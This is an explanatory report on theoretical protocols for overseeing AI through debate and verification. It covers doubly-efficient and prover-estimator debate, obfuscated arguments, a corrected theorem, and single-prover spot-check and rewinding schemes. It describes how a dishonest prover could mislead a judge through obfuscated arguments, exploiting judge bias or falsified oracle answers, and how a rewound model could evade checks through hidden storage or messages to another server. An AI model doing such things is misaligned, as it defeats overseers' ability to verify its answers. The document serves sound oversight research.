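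Ordinary chains of reasoning can be just as fragile. A 1,000-step argument is sure to pass if people are certain to accept every step, but it passes only 37% of the time if they accept each step with probability 99.9%. K is then about 1,000, and the protocol saves no human judgements because the number it needs grows with K².

Chen and colleagues, who need a similar condition for their own protocols, suggest asking several people and taking the majority answer. By a rough calculation, asking fifteen people per step lowers K to about 5 for the same argument.

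The paper's protocol still uses a great many judgements. When Bob objects, the judge collects 192d² ln 100 answers, where d is 150K rounded up. Even for K = 1 this is about 20 million answers, because the poll has to be precise enough to check Alice's probability to within 1/600. In the caffeine example, Alice would win only if the measured share fell between about 74.8% and 75.2%.

That number does not grow with T, but running a 1,000-step program directly takes at most 1,000 human answers, so the protocol starts to save human effort only above about 20 million steps. The honest side is also guaranteed only a 60% chance of winning, and bringing the error down to 1% would take a majority vote over roughly 130 repetitions. The proof is about growth rates, and a tighter one could probably lower these constants a good deal. For now, the theorem for noisy judges does not support the dramatic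 saving in the exact example.

Irving verified the logic of the proof in Lean 4, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. Irving (2023), in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*, called the result "a fairly simple theorem" and the paper "just a baby step". According to *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization*, the description published with the code, the Lean proof covers the protocol's correctness and the number of oracle queries, but not memory or any other computing time. A check like this guards against the kind of error that went unnoticed for thirteen months in the prover-estimator preprint, but it can't show that real people behave like the oracle.

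### The whole argument has to be written out

The protocol saves time for the judge but not for Alice, who has to write out the complete argument in steps that people could check, even though the judge will look at only one of them. In the 2018 theorem, by contrast, the debaters could argue about an exponentially long computation that nobody wrote down.

Some problems may have no human-checkable argument of a practical length. Brown-Cohen and Irving consider the objection that some AI computations might not break down into steps a human can check at all. They reply that human judgement and the AI's work are both computations, and that, on a widely held assumption in computer science, one ordinary computer can simulate another with at most a polynomial slowdown. A human-checkable version should then exist, but even a polynomial slowdown can make it too long to be practical. If a model needs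 10,000 steps and the human-checkable version needs the square of that, Alice has to write out 100 million steps. Brown-Cohen and Irving imagine a version as long as a language model's entire training data, for a problem the model can solve quickly with learned shortcuts.

A possible remedy is to let Alice use her shortcuts and expand only the steps that Bob disputes, but this recursive version is vulnerable to obfuscated arguments.

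### Why the proof must relativize

In 1992 Adi Shamir proved IP = PSPACE, which means that a judge who can make quick checks and random choices can settle any PSPACE problem by questioning a single, untrusted prover. Since one prover can already do what the 2018 theorem showed two could do, debate's complexity class alone doesn't explain why anyone should train a second.

Debate theorists answer that Shamir's theorem does not relativize. A result relativizes if it still holds when the provers and the judge can all consult the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. Irving and Simon Marshall argued that proofs should relativize in a post that Hilton (2025), in *UK AISI Alignment Team*, includes in the institute's series on debate. They argue that people behave like oracles. A judge can question a person, but nobody can write down that person's judgement as a formula, so a proof that needs the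 formula is useless when the judge is human.

Shamir's proof needs the formula because it turns logic into algebra, replacing "x and y" with x times y and "not x" with 1 − x. The resulting polynomial agrees with the original formula when the variables are 0 (false) or 1 (true). It also has values at other numbers, such as x = 5, and the judge uses these to catch lies. Two different polynomials of degree 10 in one variable agree at no more than ten points. So if the prover gives a false polynomial and the judge tests it at a point chosen at random from a million, she will catch the lie at least 99.999% of the time.

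Now suppose part of the formula is a person's answer to a written question, with the question coded as a string of zeros and ones. The judge can ask about the string 0110, but to run Shamir's protocol she would have to ask about a string whose second entry is 5, and no question has that code.

A cleverer proof could not extend the theorem to all oracles. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite 1994 work by Richard Chang and others showing that IP = PSPACE is false for almost every random oracle. They note that the PCP theorem, which lets a judge test a suitably encoded proof by reading only three random bits of it, also fails when the computation includes a black box.

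The proof of the 2018 debate theorem involves no such translation. The debaters take turns choosing statements, and at the end the judge makes one ordinary check. If that check includes a question to a person, the judge asks it and the rest of the proof stays the same. It is the competition that helps here. Suppose that a task depends on whether an odd number of 1,000 people would answer "yes", and that Alice misreports one answer. A judge facing only Alice may have to check nearly all the answers to find the lie, while a rival debater can point to it. (This example assumes exact answers, because noise would make the task hopeless for debate too.)

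Even with a second prover, some proofs do not relativize. In 1997 Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian used algebraic methods to shorten games between two competing provers, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that those methods do not relativize.

According to Chen and colleagues, the aim of relativization "has driven researchers" to study debate. This explains why theorists stayed with debate better than it explains the idea's origin, which Irving traced in 2019 to amplification and AlphaGo. Insisting on results that relativize gave theorists a reason to set aside the large literature on single provers. That literature turned out to be more useful than this suggests, because one prover can be enough for restricted kinds of computation or oracle.

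Irving and Marshall offered the requirement that proofs relativize as a rule of thumb. It does not apply when the judge is a program that everyone can inspect, such as a proof checker. Meeting it also isn't enough to make a protocol useful, because a shared oracle represents what people can judge but not what only a model can judge.

### The employers or the mathematics

Some of these modelling choices, most clearly the noisy oracle, look like the work of people at a company that trains language models. Brown-Cohen and colleagues justify the oracle by noting that developers already treat human ratings as random draws in reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model treats disagreement between people as sampling noise, though it could instead mean that a question is badly posed or that people hold different values. The way the theory accounts for human judgement and computation would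 also suit a developer, who pays for each human rating and has plenty of computing power.

Other explanations fit just as well. Complexity theorists everywhere routinely count queries to an oracle, and the efficient honest prover came from university research on delegating computation. In their 2026 paper on how much a judge has to read, Brown-Cohen and colleagues returned to all-powerful debaters. It would be odd for Google DeepMind staff to write this paper if the company had insisted on realistic models of its products. The researchers seem to have chosen assumptions to suit each question.

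The demand for relativization comes mostly from the mathematics rather than from any institution, since IP = PSPACE fails for a random oracle. UK AISI did not originate it. The 2023 paper from Google DeepMind gave this failure of single-prover theorems as its reason for using competing provers, months before Irving moved to government. He seems to have brought the argument with him, but he had led research teams at both OpenAI and DeepMind, so it is hard to separate his own agenda from his employers'.

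However, the mathematics doesn't require theorists to treat the judge as a black box. Lechner and colleagues, for example, required debaters to learn the judge's standards. Chen and colleagues kept the black box, but UK AISI helped fund their work, so their agreement is only weak evidence that theorists unconnected to the original group would have framed the problem the same way.

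## Obfuscated arguments and prover-estimator debate

In recursive debate, Alice outlines her argument, and the debaters expand only the part in dispute, as in the prime-counting game. This saves a lot of work, but it requires the honest debater to know which part to dispute. When OpenAI researchers tried debate with people, the honest debaters often didn't know which part to pick.

### Human debates at OpenAI in 2019

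Beth Barnes, Paul Christiano, Long Ouyang and Geoffrey Irving ran these experiments in the second half of 2019, with people in place of AI debaters. They reasoned that if some set of rules let a layperson get honest answers from physicists, developers could use similar rules to train a model that knows more than its supervisors. They also thought that if no rules worked for people, it would probably be hard to find rules that worked for models.

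In each debate, two people who understood a physics problem argued in front of a judge who didn't. One of them honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a wrong one. Most of the questions came from a book called *Thinking Physics*, which has short problems that need little mathematics but are easy to get wrong. One asks what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube with a large air bubble in it melts. (It stays the same.)

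The team wanted judges to pick the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes with the debate. They had first planned to test whether debate beat weaker methods by a statistically significant margin, but they decided that honesty ought to have an obvious advantage.

In the early debates, even smart, motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate were unreliable. Dishonest debaters dodged questions and steered the discussion away from their weak points, so the researchers made debaters choose one claim at a time and argue about that. Dishonest debaters could still exploit ambiguous wording. One argued that when the air escapes from an iceberg, the iceberg's displacement increases, so the water spills over. The debater could take "the iceberg" to mean the ice alone when the opponent questioned the increase, and the ice and air together when the opponent questioned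 the spill. The researchers added cross-examination to make debaters specify what such phrases meant.

One remaining problem was that the rules treated an argument as correct if the opponent couldn't point to a flaw. Barnes ran into this when she played both sides of a debate about whether water squirts equally far from two pipes. She knew that without friction it must, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. As the dishonest debater, she argued that one pipe squirts further, using Bernoulli's principle that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this was wrong but couldn't find the mistake.

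### Flaws that neither side can find

In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* reported that dishonest debaters could often create obfuscated arguments on purpose. In an obfuscated argument, both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong, but only a few steps are flawed and neither debater knows which. The argument is also too large for anyone to have much chance of finding a flaw by checking steps at random. Irving and others had pointed out years earlier that playing a debate optimally might take too much computation. The new finding was that people could build such arguments about ordinary physics questions, and that they looked much like honest arguments.

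A simple way to build an obfuscated argument is to use facts that nobody knows. Suppose Alice wants to defend a statement F that both debaters know is false. She picks a digit of pi far beyond any that people can compute and claims that the digit is even, and that if the digit is even, then F is true. The first claim is false if the digit is odd, and the second is false if it is even, because F is false. Exactly one claim is therefore false, but Bob has no better than an even chance of picking it. Alice can split each claim again using other unknown facts. After ten rounds of splitting, there are 1,024 small claims and only one is false, so if Bob picks a path at random, he misses the false claim 99.9% of the time.

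In the physics debates, the dishonest debater picked subclaims that an honest person might make, rather than arguing about the digits of pi, which would have made a judge suspicious. Each subclaim was probably true if the debater's answer was right and about 50% likely to be true if that answer was wrong. After enough rounds, the debater had a set of false but plausible statements to build on.

The judge can't reject every long argument that fails if one step is wrong, because honest arguments can have the same form. An expert may know the answer through intuition built up over hundreds of problems, but may need a long chain of steps to justify it in a way a layperson can check. Every step the judge checks in an honest argument is right, but so is almost every step in an obfuscated one. Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of some honest arguments and found that the judge often had to be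 at least 99% confident about a single step to side with the honest debater, which they thought was probably unreasonable.

They concluded that the PSPACE and NEXP theorems had made them too optimistic. With debaters limited to polynomial time, they now thought debate could reach only MA, which is roughly NP with a verifier that can also use randomness. In practice, the judge could trust only arguments short enough for the debaters to write out in full, or robust enough that a few errors wouldn't matter. Doubly-efficient debate later worked within the first limit, that arguments be short enough to write out.

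This evidence came from a few debates, and Barnes and Christiano had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. Still, the problem appeared without anyone looking for it, in debates between people who were trying to make the method work.

OpenAI let its researchers publish this result, although it weakened the case for debate, a method they had invented there. The company still employed Barnes in April 2021, when she discussed debate on the podcast AXRP (2021). The result did the company little harm, though, because no OpenAI product depended on debate.

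### How prover-estimator debate works

Nobody had a theoretical answer to the problem until Brown-Cohen and colleagues posted the first version of prover-estimator debate on 16 June 2025.

*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) explains the idea with a pull request that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. A reviewer can be fairly sure it contains bugs without knowing where they are, and the programmer may not know either. In earlier recursive debates, a reviewer who couldn't name a bug lost. In the new protocol, the reviewer only has to say how likely each part is to be wrong, and the programmer has to find fault with those estimates.

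Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. They play as follows:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives the probability that the claim under debate is true. The protocol makes a random draw with Bob's probability, and Alice gets a small reward if the draw matches her answer.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too high, too low or about right. She then splits the claim into subclaims.
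3. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim, which can depend on how the earlier ones turned out.
4. The protocol draws "true" or "false" for each subclaim with Bob's probabilities and works out whether the main claim would follow. If the result is higher or lower than Bob's earlier probability in the direction Alice named, she gains the difference. If it is off in the other direction, she loses the difference.
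5. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the claim under debate, and they return to step 2.
6. Once a subclaim is simple enough, a person judges it, and Alice gains or loses in the same way.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. The stakes rise by a fixed factor each round, so Bob loses more by being caught later than he could have gained earlier.

### Why the honest prover wins

Completeness means that an honest prover can always earn a certain minimum reward. Suppose Alice makes a true claim and supports it with ten true subclaims, at least six of which must hold for the claim to follow. A person can judge each subclaim directly. The opening draw is worth 1/4, the consistency check 1/2 and the human judgement 1. If Bob is honest, he gives the claim and every subclaim a probability of 100%, and Alice earns 1/4 from the opening draw and nothing afterwards.

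Now suppose Bob says her main claim is only 20% likely. Her expected reward from the opening draw falls to 0.05. She says his probability is too low, and Bob has to give probabilities for the subclaims.

If he now truthfully gives each of them 100%, his numbers imply that the main claim is certain. That is 80 percentage points above his earlier estimate, so Alice earns half of 0.8, which brings her total to 0.45.

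Bob can avoid this by continuing to lie. He might say there is a 40% chance that the first five subclaims are false, a 40% chance that the last five are false, and a 20% chance that all ten are true. The main claim then follows 20% of the time, as he said. But this gives each subclaim a probability of only 60%, so Alice can pick any of them and say that 60% is too low. The judge finds that the subclaim is true, and Alice earns 0.4, which again brings her total to 0.45. Either lie leaves Bob 0.2 worse off than telling the truth.

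Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove this for any number of levels. Bob can contradict himself at some level or keep lying until a person catches him, but he loses either way because the stakes rise. This works no matter how much computing power Bob has. However, Alice must be able to correctly answer every subclaim that could come up in her argument.

### Why the dishonest prover gains nothing

Soundness means that a dishonest prover can't expect that reward. Suppose Alice makes a false claim that needs all ten of her subclaims to be true. One is false, and neither debater can tell which. Under the old rules, Bob would pick a subclaim at random and lose nine times out of ten.

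Under the new rules, Bob gives the main claim a probability of zero. He says that exactly one of the ten subclaims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one, so he gives each a probability of 90%. Alice has to pick one and say whether his probability is too high or too low. If she says "too low", she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 one time out of ten, so her average gain is zero. Saying "too high" does no better.

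Bob's probabilities have to depend on one another for this to work. If the first nine subclaims are true, he must say that the tenth is certainly false. If he treated the ten as independent, the main claim would have a 35% chance of being true, which would contradict his first estimate. In 2020, Barnes and Christiano had already made debaters' answers conditional on earlier answers for a similar reason.

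In general, Bob won't know how many subclaims are false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that he can still find probabilities that Alice can't tell apart from the truth. They start with poor estimates and look for a test, built from Alice's strategy, that on average distinguishes the estimates from the true answers. If they find one, they shift the estimates to correct the difference and look again. Each shift brings the estimates closer to the truth by at least a fixed amount, so the process must end. Alice then has no test left that she could use to reliably choose which estimate to attack or in which direction.

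This is also why Bob needs only moderately more computation than Alice. His strategy is the list of shifts, and each shift uses Alice's strategy as a subroutine. Brown-Cohen and colleagues bound the size of his computation by a constant times q·2^(3q)·n·d²/η², where q is the number of subclaims per split, n is the length of the question, d is the number of levels, and η is how much extra reward a dishonest Alice can still expect. If q stays fixed, the bound grows only in proportion to the question's length and the square of the number of levels.

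However, the factor 2^(3q) is about a billion when q is ten. A tighter proof might reduce it, but for now the bound doesn't show that Bob could match Alice on a realistic budget. No one can run the procedure that produces Bob's strategy either, because each shift requires knowing the true answers. The theorem shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but training would still have to find it.

The proof also depends on who commits to a strategy first. Honest Alice does well against every Bob, so she can choose her strategy first. Bob's estimates are designed to withstand one particular Alice, so he has to respond to her strategy. The result is a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which a leader chooses the best strategy given that a follower will make the best reply. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore suggest that developers update Bob several times for every update to Alice.

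At such an equilibrium, Alice answers nearly all questions correctly. If the assumptions about her arguments each fail for at most 1% of questions and both players are very close to their best play, she gets fewer than 5% wrong. This is an average over questions, so the judge may still be misled in a particular debate.

### Why the argument must be stable

The guarantee for honest provers requires the argument to be stable, meaning that tiny changes in the subclaims' probabilities can't decide the outcome. Suppose ten subclaims are all true, but Bob treats them as independent and gives each a probability of 0.9. If the main claim needs all ten, its probability falls to 0.9^10, or about 0.35, so small doubts about the subclaims become a large doubt about the main claim. If any six are enough, its probability is still about 0.998.

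Bob can respond to an honest argument that needs all ten subclaims the same way he responded to the obfuscated one. He says that exactly one of the ten is false and gives each a probability of 90%. Since all ten are true, Alice gains 0.1 whichever she picks, while a liar gains nothing on average. But if the argument has three levels with ten subclaims at each split, Bob can spread his doubt over 1,000 small claims and give each a probability of 99.9%. Honest Alice then gains only 0.001, which is no better than checking one of the claims at random. Barnes and Christiano couldn't tell these honest and dishonest arguments apart in 2020.

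Instability therefore makes the protocol less useful, but soundness still holds, so a dishonest Alice can't expect the full honest reward. If a question has no stable argument, training may fail to reward the right answer, and Alice's average reward will be low. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that developers could use her average reward to tell whether training has worked. Bob has to be well trained for this, because a weak Bob would let a dishonest Alice get more reward than the theorem allows.

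They consider stability a natural requirement. Scientists who combine many studies in a meta-analysis often leave out each study in turn to see whether the conclusion changes, and they trust the conclusion less if it depends on a single study. In the pull-request example, Alice could provide many tests of her code, so that the case for it would still hold if Bob doubted any one of them.

Brown-Cohen and Irving describe a general way to make an argument stable, based on John von Neumann's work on building reliable machines from unreliable parts. For each fact that a person would have to judge, Alice supplies several independent pieces of evidence, and the majority decides. But if she offers three studies that used the same faulty data, they will all support the same wrong answer, and the protocol may reward her for reporting it. Safety then depends on the assumption that the evidence is independent,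 which the protocol can't check. Brown-Cohen and Irving leave open whether human judges could check it.

### Barnes's objection

Barnes, who by then had founded METR, commented on the post announcing the preprint that she was impressed by the technical work but didn't think it should be "a substantial update about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem". She also called the words "avoiding obfuscation" in the paper's title a bit misleading and believed the authors would change them, but the July 2026 version still has them.

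Jacob Pfau, a colleague of Irving's at UK AISI, asked Barnes whether she thought the theorem's result about a small Bob was too weak to matter in practice, or whether she had known all along that obfuscation threatened only completeness. She said she had always seen it as a completeness problem. A judge can be safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, but it is hard to accept the honest arguments that look the same. Barnes didn't think the new protocol solved the examples in her 2020 post.

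Irving replied "I agree with this!" to Barnes's first comment, and he and Brown-Cohen had already written in the post that they had not shown whether most questions have stable arguments. So they and Barnes mainly disagreed about how much credit the result deserved. Barnes seems right that it leaves the original problem largely open, but refusing to trust obfuscated arguments is less trivial than she suggests in her reply. The 2019 rules accepted any argument that the opponent couldn't refute, whereas the new protocol removes the reward for an obfuscated argument without anyone having to recognise it as obfuscated.

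Another commenter, Thomas Kwa, asked which claims might have no stable argument. Barnes replied that the definition ruled out any argument in which errors could accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be right. Irving added that Alice must also be able to answer her own subclaims. Otherwise she could use algebra like that in Shamir's proof to produce plenty of independent evidence for almost anything, in the form of subclaims she couldn't answer.

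Barnes saw two ways forward. Obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, perhaps because they are hard to build for most questions or because honest debaters can usually find a compact, stable argument. Or a better protocol might detect when the debaters would know where a flaw was if there were one. For example, mathematicians can quickly tell whether a proposed step is right in a proof that a primality test works, but nobody can quickly tell whether a huge number has no factor in a certain range. A protocol that could distinguish these cases might safely accept some long, fragile arguments.

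She was more interested in experiments than in further pure theory, and Irving agreed that the field needed more experiments. He said most studies since 2019 had been too small or otherwise too weak to detect obfuscation.

Other commenters asked about the assumptions behind soundness. One asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't. Irving replied that the two should be the same model or similar ones, and that if Alice were much stronger, she could make arguments that Bob couldn't defend against. Charlie Steiner asked about judges with a consistent bias, such as one who always finds cheerful claims more likely. Alice could choose subclaims that exploited the bias and then catch Bob whether he agreed with the judge or with the facts. Irving accepted that systematic errors could break the method and called this "a big issue".

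### The error and its correction

The main theorem of the 2025 preprint was wrong, though none of the commenters mentioned a mistake in the proof. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun fixed the theorem in the July 2026 version, mainly by changing the definition of stability.

The first version defined stability using conditional probabilities. If Bob's estimate for each subclaim was close to the truth after every possible outcome of the earlier subclaims, the error in the main claim had to be smaller than the largest error in the subclaims, so errors would shrink on the way up. A vote among ten subclaims passes this test easily, because the definition prevents Bob's doubts from occurring together.

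But a dishonest Bob can correlate his doubts. Suppose all ten subclaims are true, and Bob says there is a 10% chance that they are all false. He gives the first subclaim a probability of 90%. If it comes out true, he correctly gives the other nine 100%. If it comes out false, he gives them 0%, which is as wrong as possible. Because his estimates are far from the truth after that one outcome, the old definition doesn't limit how much damage he can do. But the outcome occurs in only 10% of debates, so Alice can't gain much from it.

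The corrected version uses marginal probabilities instead. A subclaim's marginal probability is its overall chance of being true, averaged over every way the others could turn out. In this example it is 90% for each of the ten. Alice works out these probabilities and challenges the subclaim for which Bob's is furthest from the truth. The new definition measures how wrong the main claim can be, however Bob arranges his doubts, if none of his marginal probabilities is off by more than a given amount.

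The arrangement makes a large difference, as the ten subclaims show when each has a marginal probability of 0.9:

| What the main claim needs | Its probability if doubts are independent | Its probability if Bob arranges them to do the most damage |
|---|---|---|
| At least six of the ten | 0.998 | 0.8 |
| All ten | 0.35 | 0 |

Bob brings the vote down to 0.8 by saying there is a 10% chance that the first five subclaims are false and a separate 10% chance that the last five are. For the claim that needs all ten, he says, as before, that exactly one subclaim is false, which brings that claim down to zero.

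The new definition measures the damage as ρ, the largest possible error in the main claim divided by the largest error in the subclaims. The vote has ρ = 2, because errors of 0.1 can become an error of 0.2. The argument that needs all ten has ρ = 10. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that ρ equals "fractional block sensitivity", which mathematicians already used to study how easily a yes-or-no function's output flips when its inputs change.

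The first version required ρ to be less than 1, so errors always had to shrink. The corrected version lets them grow, but honest Alice's guaranteed reward is then only 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of levels. With three levels, the vote guarantees her 1/16. An argument that needs every subclaim guarantees her 1/10,000, which is less than the 1 in 1,000 chance of finding a single flaw by checking one of its small claims at random. Barnes's complaint about proofs that need every step to be right therefore still applies. The new definition allows such proofs, but the protocol has no advantage over random checking for them.

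The correction kept the protocol's basic idea but changed the theorem's guarantee. A vote among independent pieces of evidence seemed to remove nearly all the error at each level under the first definition, but a dishonest Bob can double the error at each level under the corrected one, even with a vote.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues had taken care with the proof. Their acknowledgements thank six people for detailed comments, four of them at UK AISI or Google DeepMind. They also thank Lean, the proof-checking language, for rejecting Irving's incomplete understanding of earlier versions of the proof. The team evidently did not check the whole published theorem in Lean, which would have rejected it.

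Barnes, who questioned the importance of the result soon after it appeared, was independent of the authors' employers but had long been part of the same small group. The outside researchers who found the mathematical error were complexity theorists who had not published on debate before.

The people who found the error didn't need a company's models, data or permission, since the proof was public. In this case the authors' employment at a company and a government body didn't prevent independent checking, and the authors credited the people who corrected them. The difficulty was finding specialists with a reason to read the proof line by line, which would have been just as hard for a university group or a small nonprofit.

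## Single-prover results from universities

Debate needs two capable models, and it works only if one of them argues for the truth. University researchers have more often studied what a verifier can learn from a single prover that may be lying. Their early papers dealt with questions a computer could settle without human judgement. In 2026 cryptographers extended the approach to some questions that depend on people's answers, for which debate theorists had relied on a second prover.

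### Games between a prover and a verifier

In the prover-verifier games that Anil and colleagues introduced in 2021, both players are neural networks. The prover sends one message about a yes-or-no question, such as whether a program meets its specification, and the verifier answers. The verifier is trained to answer correctly, and the prover is trained to get a "yes" whatever the correct answer is. Training against such a prover rewards the verifier for accepting only messages it can check.

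Hammond and Adam-Day (2025), in *Neural Interactive Proofs*, identified two limits on what the game can guarantee. First, it covers only NP, the problems with hints that a verifier can check quickly, because the prover sends only one message. Second, the game's equilibria may not correspond to valid proof systems. Anil and colleagues had shown that they do, but only under restrictions on the players' strategies, such as requiring the prover to always send the same message about the same question. Hammond and Adam-Day proved that the correspondence can fail without these restrictions, using a counterexample in which a valid proof system exists, but an equilibrium need not be valid and a valid system need not be an equilibrium. Training could therefore converge on a verifier that accepts false claims.

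Their own protocol allows many messages and scores both players on the worst case. Suppose the verifier wrongly rejects the hardest correct program 5% of the time and wrongly accepts the most deceptive incorrect one 10% of the time. The verifier's loss is the sum, 0.15. The prover's loss is the difference, −0.05, so the prover gains when false claims get through. Hammond and Adam-Day proved that a pair of strategies is a valid proof system exactly when it is an approximate Stackelberg equilibrium in which the verifier commits first. (In prover-estimator debate, the prover commits first.)

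The worst case matters because a prover that writes the programs can choose which ones the verifier sees. A verifier that accepts one bad program in a thousand has a low average error, but the prover can submit that program every time. Ordinary training reduces the average error, which Hammond and Adam-Day prove is enough for sufficiently regular problems. For other problems, they propose a third model that searches for inputs on which the verifier fails. Their verifier also learns from labelled examples, so somebody has to know the right answers to some questions. For tasks beyond human ability, the verifier would have to generalise from easier tasks.

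Amit and colleagues (2024) kept the verifier fixed and trained only the prover. Their self-proving models give an answer and then prove it correct through an existing interactive proof. According to Chen and colleagues, the guarantee against false answers holds for every question, but the model has to prove its right answers only on average over some distribution of questions. This seems sensible, since a false proof could do harm, whereas the loss from a failed proof is a wasted good answer.

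Both approaches work only if a valid interactive proof exists. Shamir's theorem shows that every PSPACE problem has one, but it doesn't apply when the computation includes questions to a person.

### The impossibility result

Barbara, Chiesa and Guan (2025) proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM do not Exist* that there are no succinct arguments for computations that query a random oracle. A succinct argument lets a verifier check a long computation with far less work than running it, and it only has to resist cheating provers that run in polynomial time. In the random oracle model (ROM), an oracle gives every possible question a fixed random answer. The theorem holds even when the prover and verifier can exchange messages.

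Chen and colleagues explain that the difficulty comes from programs whose output depends on every answer. If a lying prover alters one of 1,000 answers, a verifier who checks 44 at random has only a 4.4% chance of finding it. Because the oracle's answers are random, she can't infer anything about the rest from the ones she has checked.

The result, first posted in May 2024, came from cryptography and ruled out one way of building proofs that verify other proofs. Ziyi Guan, a co-author, later co-wrote two of the 2026 papers on AI oversight.

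### Spot checks on robust computations

Chen and colleagues avoid the impossibility by covering only ε-robust computations, whose output stays the same whenever at most a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong. To produce a false output, a prover has to falsify more than that fraction of the answers, so a random sample will probably include a false one.

Suppose the output can change only if at least 10% of the answers are false. If it has changed, a randomly chosen answer is true with probability at most 0.9, so the chance that 44 random samples include no false answer is at most 0.9^44, or about 1%. The number of samples needed does not depend on the length of the computation. At five minutes per answer, a person can check 44 answers in 3 hours and 40 minutes, while checking a million would take about 83,000 hours.

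Sampling isn't enough by itself. The prover could wait to hear which answers the verifier wants and make up the rest, or it could supply true answers that don't lead to the output it claims. The paper's most efficient protocol for robust computations prevents both:

1. The prover runs the whole program and records every question to the oracle with its answer.
2. It sends the verifier a short fingerprint of this record, computed with a hash function. Finding a different record with the same fingerprint would take too much computation.
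3. Using a cryptographic method that Joe Kilian published in 1992, it convinces the verifier that it knows a record that matches the fingerprint and leads to the claimed output. The verifier does not have to read the record.
4. The verifier picks random entries, and the prover reveals them. The verifier puts the same questions to the oracle and rejects if any answer differs.

Later questions may depend on earlier answers, which makes it harder to say how many answers are wrong. If a prover misreports whether clause 12 of a contract concerns liability, the program's later questions may be entirely different. Under the definition of robustness, only the misreport counts as wrong, as long as the later questions get true answers.

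Chen and colleagues also give protocols that are secure against provers with unlimited computing power. These still need few human answers, but the verifier's computing time grows with the product of ε, the number of oracle answers and the circuit's depth (the length of its longest chain of dependent steps). With ε at 10% and a million answers, that is on the order of 100,000 times the depth. The verifier can reduce this computing time by using more human answers, because a computation that tolerates 10% false answers also tolerates 0.1%. Setting ε to 0.1% cuts this part of the computing time a hundredfold but requires about a hundred times as many human answers.

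As in doubly-efficient debate, a real model would have to predict what a person would say. If its predictions are right 99% of the time, all 44 sampled answers match only 64% of the time, so the verifier would reject an honest prover in more than a third of cases. A more lenient verifier who took 100 samples and tolerated up to four mismatches would accept this honest prover 99.7% of the time, and a prover with 10% false answers only 2.4% of the time.

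### Which tasks are robust

Chen and colleagues consider robustness natural when people supply the answers, because people make mistakes. They suggest developers could make more tasks robust by adding redundancy, such as rephrased questions or majority votes.

This works less well for the paper's own motivating example, a long legal contract in which every passage has to be correct. If one of 1,000 passages is bad, a prover has to falsify only one answer in 1,000. Suppose fifteen people judge each passage and the majority decides. The prover then has to falsify eight of the answers about the bad passage, but there are now 15,000 answers, so the false fraction falls to about 0.05%. The verifier would have to sample more than 6,500 answers to have a 99% chance of finding at least one of the eight. Having one person judge every passage would take only 1,000 answers.

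Majority votes protect against scattered human mistakes, but a lying prover can concentrate its false answers where they matter. In a debate about the contract, one judgement could be enough, because the opponent would point to the bad passage.

Spot checks suit tasks that combine many pieces of evidence when no single piece is decisive. For example, whether most of 10,000 customer-service replies were polite is a robust question unless the numbers of polite and impolite replies are close. Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic tasks are robust and how to express redundancy in a formal model.

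They also have a protocol that doesn't require robustness and queries the oracle only once, but the oracle has to be a low-degree polynomial. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes the program's questions and another that encodes the answers. The verifier picks a random point, gets the value of each polynomial there from the prover, and queries the oracle to check whether the second value is the right answer to the first. If the prover has falsified anything, then with a million questions and an oracle of degree 10, this check succeeds at no more than about ten million points, out of 2^128 or more in a typical cryptographic setting.

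A random point almost never corresponds to a real question, so the oracle has to answer meaningless questions. A person can't do this, which is also why Shamir's proof fails with a human judge. If the oracle is a database, extending it to a polynomial provides the answers, but the value at a random point generally depends on every entry, so somebody the verifier trusts has to compute it. Chen and colleagues present this protocol as a first step towards covering oracles that a simple machine-learning model could learn.

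### Rewinding the prover

Guan and colleagues replace the fingerprint with the AI developer's ability to restore the model to a saved state. The developer can do this because it controls the prover's computer, whereas in the usual applications of cryptographic proofs the prover runs on somebody else's computer.

Suppose the verifier wants to see answers 12 and 700 from the prover's record. She saves the prover's state just after it has settled on its record, asks for answer 12, then restores the saved state and asks for answer 700. If she asked for both in one conversation, the prover could adjust the second answer to fit the first. After the restore, the prover has no memory of the first request, so each reply can depend only on the saved state and the current question, as if the prover had written the whole record down in advance.

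Their main theorem covers ε-robust programs with S gates, n bits of input and m bits of output. The verifier first processes the program's description once, in time roughly proportional to n + m + S, and can then check it on any number of inputs. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, each check has these costs:

- The verifier's computing time is n + m + 1/ε.
- The verifier makes 1/ε oracle queries.
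- The prover's computing time is n + m + S + 1/ε.

The verifier accepts a wrong output with probability at most one third, and repeating the protocol 26 times brings this below one in a trillion. The verifier's computing time does not grow with the number of answers in the program, unlike in earlier protocols that resisted provers with unlimited computing power.

This guarantee also holds against a prover with unlimited computing power, and it needs no cryptographic assumptions. Guan and colleagues argue that such assumptions are a doubtful basis for overseeing AI, because AI systems may help break them. They cite preprints from October 2026, still under review, that present claimed refutations of the Exponential Time Hypothesis by OpenAI and by Anthropic's model Claude. The hypothesis is a widely used assumption about how long certain logic problems take to solve.

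The guarantee fails if the prover can use storage that the verifier doesn't rewind. A model that saves notes to a file or sends messages to another server could coordinate its answers across runs. The verifier therefore needs full control of the model's surroundings. A developer may have that control, but an outside auditor would usually have to rely on the company's claim that it had restored the model, so the protocol would be easiest to use inside an AI company.

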